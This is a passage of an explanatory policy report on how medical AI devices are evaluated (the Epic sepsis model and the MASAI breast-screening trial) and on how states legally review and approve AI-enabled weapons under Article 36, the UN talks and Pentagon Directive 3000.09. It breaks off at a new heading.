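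Part of the problem is that harm from medical devices of all kinds is underreported. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, reports on a study that found that at least 12,000 adverse events had not been counted. The researchers blamed the FDA for letting some companies submit "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information.

AI adds its own difficulty because a wrong answer isn't necessarily a malfunction. Suppose a hospital treats 50 patients a year with a blocked brain artery and uses a program that detects 88% of blockages. It should expect the program to miss about six. If a scanner upgrade lowers the detection rate to 78%, the program will miss about 11, but no single miss will look different from those expected under the miss rate the maker disclosed. If a radiologist catches the blockage anyway, there is no injury to report.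 If the radiologist also misses it, the case looks like human error, and the hospital may never check what the program did.

Detecting such a decline requires regular measurement rather than incident reports. In November 2026 ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised hospitals that buy such devices to agree on how to notice failures and who may switch a device off.

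### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an uncontrolled reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. The FDA had not cleared it, so no outside body had to examine the evidence before hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

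*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Abulibdeh and colleagues recount that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and still raised alerts for 18% of all patients. So only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

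This extended beyond one hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covered three studies with more than 900,000 cases and reported a combined result of 0.65, though results differed greatly between hospitals.

Epic and the researchers defined the onset of sepsis differently, one of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so Epic hadn't necessarily miscalculated. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little use to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order may look accurate in a study without giving the doctor new information.

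Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can adjust it to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on the same patients over 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with between 7% and 14% for the old one.

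That is a real improvement, but on Epic's advice the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. At the University of Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so a model that caught 60% of the rest caught about 42% of the total. The score threshold needed to catch 60% also varied between hospitals, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases without knowing it.

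The AUC also depends on what counts as a correct prediction. Studies usually take each patient's highest score, so an alert several days before sepsis begins can count as a success. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version by this method, but only 0.62 when every prediction is judged separately. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a smaller drop, but calculated that staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours.

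The 2026 study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, four years after the first outside study, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### The MASAI breast screening trial

The best evidence for any medical AI product comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the trial, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Those that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as CE-marked and authorised by the FDA. Charities and public bodies, not the manufacturer, paid for the trial.

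Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or ordinary reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises earlier results, in which AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with ordinary reading, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Those figures left doubt about the benefit, because finding more cancers helps only if they would have caused harm, and a single reader might miss some dangerous ones.

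The final results address that doubt with a count of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones, although the researchers did not test whether chance could explain these differences.

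The trial was designed to show that AI support doesn't raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This doesn't establish that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%, since the true effect could be a moderate increase. The case for the software is that it achieves results at least close to those of two radiologists while using much less of their time.

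MASAI took place in one country's screening programme and didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. It tested version 1.7 of the software, which has since changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian comparison, found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The two versions performed almost identically on interval cancers. The newer version may well be better, but nobody has shown that in a trial of MASAI's size.

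### What would have happened without certification?

The certified product did well and the uncertified one did badly, but comparing them is not a fair test of certification. Predicting sepsis is much harder than seeing a tumour, and people discuss these two products because their results were so notable. A fair comparison would need many similar products, some certified and some not, tested on the same patients.

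The recall studies can't compare certified products with uncertified ones, because every device in them had passed the FDA's review. Epic's model had not, so it doesn't appear in their figures. A product outside the system generates no recalls, so it looks safer in the records than a certified product whose maker corrects its faults. Certification's largest benefits may be that makers abandon weak programs they expect the FDA to reject and run better studies because a reviewer will read them, but the recall studies can't measure either effect.

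An FDA review might not have stopped Epic's first model. A reviewer might have objected to the billing codes or to the use of antibiotic orders as an input. But reviewers rely mostly on the maker's own tests, and Epic's looked respectable. Researchers found the problem only when they tested the model on their own patients' records.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the decision-support exemption, so some makers will now sell uncleared software that resembles cleared products. If hospitals ran both kinds on the same patients without showing clinicians the results, researchers could compare their accuracy directly. This comparison would leave out products that never reached the market, but it would be better evidence than any now available.

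### The cost of delay

Certification also harms patients when it keeps a good product from them. James Zou, senior author on Wu and colleagues' study, made this point in Medical Xpress' *Are medical AI devices evaluated appropriately?* (2021): "We don't want things to be overregulated." Zou, whose group develops medical AI, still wanted rigorous evaluation, especially for high-risk uses.

Regulatory review often takes less time than a clinical trial. The median review time for AI devices cleared in the United States in 2025 was 142 days, and European manufacturers have reported 13 to 18 months. The MASAI trial took nearly five years from its first participant to its final results. Requiring such a trial before sale would therefore add far more time than faster review could plausibly save.

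MASAI's figures give a rough estimate of the effect of delaying AI support by a year. In a country that screens a million women a year, AI support would find about 1,400 more cancers at screening. Some of those women would have learned of their cancer soon afterwards anyway, and some of the cancers might never have caused trouble. Interval cancers are a stricter measure, and the best estimate is that a year's delay would mean about 210 more of them, with a confidence interval from about 620 more to 320 fewer. The saving in radiologists' time is much more certain, and it could shorten the wait for other patients where radiologists are scarce.

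The value of testing before release depends on how many products are bad and how long a bad one would stay in use. Suppose that 80% of new programs each prevent 20 serious injuries a month, the other 20% each cause 20, and a year of testing would tell them apart. Delaying every program for that year would allow an average of 192 injuries per program that the good ones would have prevented (0.8 × 20 × 12). Releasing every program untested would cause an average of 4 injuries per program for each month the bad ones stay in use (0.2 × 20). Testing first is therefore better only if a bad program would otherwise stay in use for more than 48 months.

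With the present databases, a harmful program could plausibly go unnoticed for four years, though good monitoring would usually catch it much sooner. Outsiders took about three years to expose the weakness of Epic's first model, and many hospitals were still using it after seven years. Better monitoring would therefore strengthen the case for faster approval. Without it, faster approval would mostly shift testing onto patients whose results nobody records.

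Some patients can receive a product while it is still being tested. In the MASAI trial, about 53,000 women had their mammograms read with AI support before researchers knew whether it worked.

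## Legal review of weapons that use AI

A defence ministry can hardly run a trial like MASAI during a war, but international law obliges most states to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. This check is called a legal weapons review, and its main source is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I.

### What Article 36 requires

A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The state must assess this against the Protocol and every other rule of international law that binds it. Two states can therefore review the same weapon correctly and reach different answers, for example if only one of them has joined the ban on cluster munitions.

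The duty applies throughout procurement. Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a light review is enough while a ministry is only exploring an idea, but that reviewers should look more closely once development starts. A state that buys a finished weapon must review it too. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tells buyers not to rely on the manufacturer's or another state's view of the law in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), the standard manual for these reviews. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use and need not anticipate every misuse.

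Article 36 doesn't define its main terms. It also doesn't prescribe a method or require a committee, so a single official can do the review. The ICRC interprets it as requiring states to set up an internal procedure, which other parties to the treaty may ask about. But the article doesn't require states to publish their findings.

The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it reviews weapons under Pentagon policy. It has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. According to Buchan, American reviews cover weapons and weapon systems but not other means and methods of warfare, so some targeting software could go unreviewed. Israel has not joined the Protocol either, but it also reviews its weapons.

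The ICRC argues that a duty to review also follows from the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to ensure respect for the law of war. Buchan accepts a narrower version, in which a state outside the Protocol must review a weapon before fielding it, but only against the law of war, and need not start while the weapon is still under study.

### The legal tests in order

Reviewers first check whether the weapon belongs to a category, such as chemical weapons or anti-personnel mines, that a treaty binding their state prohibits. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a category.

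The next test is whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries to soldiers beyond what its military purpose requires. This depends mostly on the warhead, so AI rarely changes the answer, but the targets the software is allowed to attack can matter. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer could approve for use against buildings and empty vehicles but not against people.

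Reviewers then ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon fails this test if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires.

A weapon that passes all these tests could still be hard to use lawfully, because three further rules apply to each attack:

- Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks at military targets and not at civilians.
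- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to reduce harm to civilians.

Commanders usually apply these rules, because they know the situation at the time. A reviewer can't decide years in advance whether a particular strike will be proportionate, but can find out whether the weapon makes the rules harder to follow, and can attach conditions to its approval.

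Some lawyers would add a test based on the Martens clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" where no treaty covers their case. If the clause were a separate test, a reviewer could reject an accurate weapon because it leaves the decision to kill to a machine. Buchan thinks states' practice doesn't support a separate test and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules. Belgium's reviewers take the clause into account but don't apply it as a separate test.

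A reviewer who asks only whether a weapon has some lawful use will reject very little, because almost any weapon can be used lawfully in an empty desert. According to the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey of national procedures, Germany sets a better standard by looking for a "sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios" in which its forces could use the weapon lawfully.

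### A loitering munition under review

A loitering munition might fly to a chosen area, search for tanks with a camera and dive into the first one it recognises, without asking an operator. It carries a single explosive warhead, which no treaty bans. If the munition could also land and wait for a person to come near, the reviewer would have to consider the ban on anti-personnel mines. The warhead is the same as an ordinary anti-tank missile's, so it causes no new kind of suffering. The software can tell most tanks from other vehicles and the blast is small, so the munition is probably not indiscriminate by nature.

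The remaining rules are harder to apply because whether a weapon meets them can depend on where it is used. Suppose that in tests the software recognised 90% of tanks and mistook 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a stretch of desert with 20 tanks and 5 civilian vehicles, it would flag an average of 18 tanks and 0.05 civilian vehicles. In a town with 2 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, it would flag an average of 1.8 tanks and 5 civilian vehicles, so nearly three quarters of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian. The same munition could be lawful in the desert but would almost certainly be unlawful in the town.

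The risk to civilians also depends on how long the munition searches. An officer who fires an ordinary missile at a tank judges that risk from what is near the tank at that moment, but an officer who launches this munition has to consider everything that might be in the search area before it strikes. If 100 civilian vehicles an hour drive through the area, about 17 will pass in ten minutes and 200 in two hours. With an error rate of 1%, the software would mistake an average of 0.17 of them for tanks in the shorter search and 2 in the longer one.

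A reviewer might therefore approve the munition only for open country away from main roads, with a search of no more than ten minutes. Buchan describes a similar result for a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that identifies people accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they can use the vehicle.

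Conditions can also be too vague to help. Buchan discusses Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks suspected fighters to their homes, where an attack also endangers families and neighbours. Buchan wants the review to warn commanders of this danger and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each strike. But the law already requires commanders to weigh that harm. A limit on time, place or type of target is easier to follow, and an investigator can later check whether the commander kept to it.

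### What the lawyer must ask the engineer

The reviewer can work out such limits only from the engineers' test results. Buchan writes that reviewers must understand the tests well enough to judge what they mean for the law, but need not be technical experts.

The lawyer needs the error rate for each kind of vehicle as well as the average, because the software may be much worse with some kinds than with others. If the software mistook 2 of 950 cars and 8 of 50 tractors for tanks in a test, its overall error rate would be 1%, but its error rate for tractors would be 16%, which would make the munition dangerous in farmland at harvest time. The lawyer also needs to know how many vehicles of each kind the engineers tested. If the software made no mistakes with 30 buses, its true error rate for buses could still be almost 10%.

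The lawyer should then ask what the munition does in conditions that the engineers did not test, such as snow or thick smoke. It might break off the attack, refer the decision to an operator or proceed on its best estimate. If the software can't detect unfamiliar conditions, the approval should require the people who launch the munition to keep it out of them.

Some of the reviewer's questions concern things the software was not designed to recognise. The law protects soldiers who surrender, but a program that identifies tanks by their shape will not detect a crew waving a white flag. If the engineer cannot solve this, the reviewer could require that an operator watch the camera feed and be able to call off the strike. The reviewer would then need evidence that operators can do this in the time available.

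Limits on how long and where a weapon may operate also depend on engineering. A munition that finds its position by satellite may leave its permitted area if the enemy jams the signal. The lawyer should ask whether it has another way to navigate, what it does when it cannot determine its position, and whether it destroys itself or lands safely when its permitted time ends.

Good test results can still mislead if nobody knows why the software works. For instance, software that has learned to recognise the track marks behind a tank might miss tanks on a paved road and attack a bulldozer in a field. Buchan says that without a sound technical explanation, good results may be "more luck than judgement". An enemy can also exploit the patterns the software relies on, for example by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle.

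Buchan makes engineers responsible for showing that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defensive use or stable surroundings, require direct human control throughout, or reject it. Modern neural networks are hard to explain fully, so reviewers will often rely more on these restrictions than on explanations.

### National review bodies

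The ICRC's guide recommends that reviewers draw on legal, military, medical, environmental and weapons expertise. States organise their reviews very differently. The table lists the arrangements that governments described to Boulanin and Verbruggen in 2017.

| Country | Who reviews | Effect of the findings | Who can see the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Six defence ministry members, including lawyers, a technology adviser and a doctor | Advisory, but usually followed | Officials who need to know |
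| Germany | Defence ministry group led by its lawyers, with policy, equipment and operations staff | Binding unless overruled | Decided case by case |
| Netherlands | Commission chaired by the Chief of Defence, with legal, policy, equipment and medical leaders | Advisory, but the minister's decision is binding | Officials who need to know |
| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services, helped by experts | Binding, with no appeal | Officials, and sometimes the public on request |
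| Sweden | Independent delegation of legal, technical, medical and military experts, chosen by the government | Advisory | The public can request unclassified documents |

None of these governments mentioned a permanent reviewer for machine learning or statistics, though most of the review bodies could call in other experts. This mattered less when reviewers mainly assessed ammunition. The Dutch reviewers also didn't usually consider reliability, which they left to the procurement process. That division doesn't work well for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because an unreliable target recogniser is also a legal problem.

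The bodies differ in how they get their evidence. Belgium's commission can run its own tests. The Dutch commission can ask a scientific institute to run them and never accepts a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful. Sweden's delegation relies on documents from the agency that wants the weapon, but can ask for more if the tests look unscientific. In this respect, the Swedish delegation resembles a notified body that reads a manufacturer's file.

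The Dutch had approved very few weapons without conditions, which suggests real scrutiny. The number of rejections would be a poor measure of that scrutiny, because the reviewers warn applicants early if a rejection is likely, and applicants can then withdraw the request or propose another weapon.

According to official guidance that Buchan cites, Britain reviews equipment even if another country's forces already use it, and reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability. Australia published a guide in April 2024. Australian reviewers can find a weapon generally lawful but attach "employment considerations". Under the guide, the review of autonomous weapons extends from their inception through their years in service.

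Australia has also tried to spread good practice. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports on the third expert meeting convened by the Australian government, held in Geneva in March 2025. At the first meeting, in 2023, several participants said that users of an autonomous weapon and their legal advisers need to know the conditions for which reviewers approved it.

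### How many states review their weapons

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Buchan takes the second figure from *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist, and there seems to be no better recent count. Those countries include the United States and Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol, so at most about one in ten parties is known to meet the obligation to review new weapons.

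The true number may be higher, because a state can review its weapons without telling anyone, and some may have started doing reviews since 2019. Many parties also buy few new weapons, but they still have to review the ones they buy. A small ministry without specialists may find it hardest to question an exporter's claims about its software.

### Can a state judge its own weapons?

The most technical objection to these reviews is that nobody can predict how an AI weapon will behave. Buchan answers that reviewers can restrict it to conditions in which its behaviour is well understood. This works for dangers that somebody has thought of, such as heavy civilian traffic, but not for failures that nobody foresaw. And if a system keeps learning in use, it is no longer the system that the reviewer approved. Honest reviewers will often refuse to approve weapons like that.

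Reviewers may also be unable to keep up with software changes. In 2017, Sweden's delegation was conducting two or three reviews a year, while developers may now change a drone's software every few weeks. In April 2026 the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv to discuss how to review weapons that many groups develop and modify, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a note from Harvard Law School's PILAC research programme.

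Secrecy makes it hard to judge the quality of reviews. A ministry can justify withholding test results to hide a weapon's weaknesses from an enemy, but this doesn't justify keeping the whole process secret. Without helping an enemy, it could publish its procedure, the number of reviews it completes each year and how often it attaches conditions. Sweden already lets the public request unclassified documents.

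The more serious problem is that the ministry that wants the weapon also decides whether it is lawful. The ministry has reasons to be careful, because an unlawful weapon can make the state responsible for violations and expose its commanders to prosecution. But these incentives are weakest for errors that mainly hurt foreign civilians, who may never learn which weapon harmed them.

Sweden's delegation is the best of the national bodies because it is independent of the armed forces. But it can only advise, and it relies on evidence from the agency that wants the weapon. A state could set up an independent body whose decisions are binding, as New Zealand's are, and let it repeat a random sample of the tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Staff with security clearance could repeat the tests in secret.

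Even good national reviews would not create a common standard. The law sets no maximum error rate, so two careful states could test the same munition, get the same results and still disagree about whether to use it in a town.

### The UN talks in 2026

From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), the group wrote that states "should" conduct legal reviews and review later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon finds and attacks targets. It encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily. It also wanted them to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A reviewer would set these same limits for the loitering munition.

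*Box IV* (2026), a March statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for these provisions to become binding. By the group's final session, which began on 31 August, states "must" conduct reviews under the draft, but "in accordance with their legal obligations". Despite the word "must", this wording would not oblige a state to conduct reviews if it had no existing obligation to do so.

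The transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records a long argument over which changes should trigger a new review. Mexico and Belgium had concerns about the word "substantial", and Britain preferred "material", which it considered more familiar to weapons reviewers. Some delegations wanted to delete the provision. Ukraine defended it and pointed out that some states outside Additional Protocol I review weapons effectively, while some parties to the protocol have no review procedure.

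Nearly 130 countries agreed on the group's final text in early September, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Before the adoption, Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, said for the record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations and that the text created no new ones (United Nations transcript). Austria later complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced the removal of important paragraphs at the last minute (United Nations transcript of the meeting).

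The convention's Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do with this text. Most states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a critical account by a supporter of binding rules. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The drafting is to continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

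The conference added no duty to review weapons, and because the group works by consensus, any state can block a binding duty. A ministry could already write the draft's limits on targets, time and area into its own approvals without a treaty, and require a new review when a software update changes how a munition selects its targets.

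## How defence ministries approve military AI

A weapon can pass its legal review and still be unreliable or hard to control. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon therefore also requires a "senior review" for certain autonomous weapons, in which top officials must approve the weapon twice. In June 2026 the president ordered an update to the directive by 3 September, but in early December the January 2023 text still seemed to be the latest public version.

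### Which weapons go to senior review

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition that searches an area for tanks and dives into the first one it recognises. The officer who launches it chooses a type of target but not a particular tank. Under the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), naming a model of tank is too general to count as selecting a target, so the munition is autonomous.

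The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review. A weapon that an operator supervises and can stop is exempt if it defends bases, ships or vehicles and fires only at equipment, such as incoming missiles. A weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment is also exempt. A gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship can go through ordinary procurement, as long as the Navy records why it is exempt. The munition is an offensive weapon, so it needs the review.

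### Two approvals

The Army sends its request to the under secretary of defense for policy. Three officials decide at each stage, and all three have to agree.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
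| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine let them do so |
| Limits on the attack | The design keeps to the intended time and area and accounts for risks to non-targets | Not listed separately, but the tests should cover it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and the service monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
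| Tests | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

At both stages, the officials also check that any AI follows the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, which include minimising unintended bias and being able to switch off a system that misbehaves.

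Formal development usually begins after a preliminary design review, so at the first approval the officials see designs and plans but no finished weapon. This is the time to settle any limits a lawyer might want on the munition, such as searching for no more than ten minutes and only in open country. If the officials raise these limits only at the second approval, the Army may have spent years on a munition that can't reliably stay within them.

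Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count, but a service can't avoid the second approval by calling a weapon a prototype if troops will use it in operations.

The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but it sets no maximum failure rate. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

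The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is even less definite. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 directive nor the 2023 version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. In practice, the officials who sign the approvals must decide. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US government says the phrase is flexible on purpose, because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. It adds that the phrase doesn't require manual control. An officer's decision to launch the munition into a particular area for ten minutes could be enough, but that decision involves little judgement if the officer doesn't know what traffic to expect there or how often the software is wrong.

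### The working group and the waiver

The three officials can't examine test data in detail, so a working group supports them. It brings together ten Pentagon offices, including those responsible for policy, acquisition, engineering, law, AI and operational testing. A military service can also ask the group in advance whether a weapon needs senior review and which problems the officials are likely to raise.

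The group gives the officials a wider range of expertise than most of the national legal reviewers have. But every member must be a government employee or serve in the armed forces, and the directive asks the group to help consider the full range of the Pentagon's interests. No member is assigned to represent civilians who might be near a target. The group has no vote, so its test specialist can warn the officials but can't stop them.

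In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who sign approvals can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver removes the two approvals and the checks that go with them, but the directive still separately requires the service to test the weapon and have lawyers review it. Without senior officials checking, a service in a hurry could do the testing and legal review badly.

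*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. The main text must be unclassified, but the Pentagon can put details in a classified annex. A weapon could be in combat for four weeks before the committees learn of the waiver, so they can object to its continued use but can't prevent the first strikes.

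### How often the Pentagon has used it

In March 2019, more than six years after the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive on autonomous weapons, a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the directive's senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In 2022, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reported that no part of the Pentagon had yet tried to pass the review.

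The exemptions explain some of this, because many autonomous weapons already in use were defensive. Misunderstanding of the directive may explain more. CSIS quotes an Army colonel working on counter-drone weapons, who said in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise each engagement. The directive contains no such rule. Officers who believed that it banned autonomous weapons had no reason to apply for approval, so the review may have discouraged some projects that were never submitted to it.

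The 2023 revision was partly meant to clear this up. It added the working group and a one-page flow chart that ends in either approval or an instruction not to develop or field the weapon. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts found the new version more helpful than restrictive, because it made a vague process clear enough for a programme manager to follow. The arms control scholar Michael Klare saw it as a green light for autonomous weapons. These views are compatible, since a clearer process makes it easier to seek approval for such weapons.

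The Pentagon appears to have used the procedure since then. In October 2023 an official declined to discuss particular weapons but told DefenseScoop that the rigour of the new version "is being put into practice". The Pentagon's earlier answers had not suggested this. It has still not published the number of reviews, approvals or refusals. In July 2026 Just Security found no reports that American forces had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also found no Pentagon statement that they had not.

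Even the Pentagon's own descriptions of its directive on autonomous weapons remain unreliable. In June 2026 an official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". This is wrong, because senior review exists to decide whether forces may have weapons that select and attack targets without further human involvement.

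### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In it, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls on the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also calls for rigorous testing and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The memorandum doesn't specify which parts of the directive should change, so the update could speed up senior review, extend it to more software, or both.

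Critics had reason to expect looser rules. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that a Pentagon AI memo from January had apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgement. The directive containing that requirement was still in force, so it is unclear how much the memo changed for weapons.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the presidential memorandum. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the dangers to American troops. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, whether allies know about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who is responsible for limiting harm to civilians, and he wanted answers by 26 June. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS spoke to the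 senator the week after the letter.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the armed forces would put reliability first in the weapons they deploy, and that Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions about force into law. His claim about reliability is plausible for weapons that might hit the soldiers who launch them, but less so when errors would harm only foreign civilians.

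Because the update is missing, a programme manager in the services who applies for approval now has to follow a text that the president has ordered replaced, and could face different questions at the second approval. The Pentagon must tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, so legislators may learn of a new version before the public does. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, which could contain some of the most important rules.

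### The Coons and Reed bill

The Pentagon's leaders can change a directive whenever they want, but changing a statute requires a vote in Congress. On 8 June, Democratic senators Coons and Reed (2026) proposed putting the reviews into law. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, with continuous human oversight.

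Their bill is stricter than the directive in several ways. It covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so it could reach some targeting software that the directive may miss. The first review would come before prototyping. Approvals would last three years, and weapons exempt under the old rules could also need a review. The bill forbids the Pentagon from using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also forbids using autonomous weapons for lethal force without "appropriate human judgement", a term it still doesn't define.

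The bill is weaker than the directive in other ways. The under secretary for research and engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, would carry out both reviews, even though the job includes getting new technology into use. The under secretary would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding, whereas under the directive the vice chairman and the policy chief can each block a weapon that the under secretary supports. The under secretary could also waive an updated legal review during a conflict or for a "compelling national interest".

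One of the bill's exceptions covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. The defence secretary could exempt such a weapon after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, if no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. This is the right test, because human supervision is valuable only if it improves the result. The exception would also give a committee outside the Pentagon the power to refuse, which nobody has now. But courts might strike down that power, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber of Congress can't veto an executive decision by itself.

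In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the bill into its draft of the annual defence act, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, which could reveal faults that no single unit sees often enough to recognise. The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House version mostly told the Pentagon to update its own policy. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both versions. This text may have changed or dropped some of the Senate's rules, and Congress still had to pass it.

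### Can a supplier set limits?

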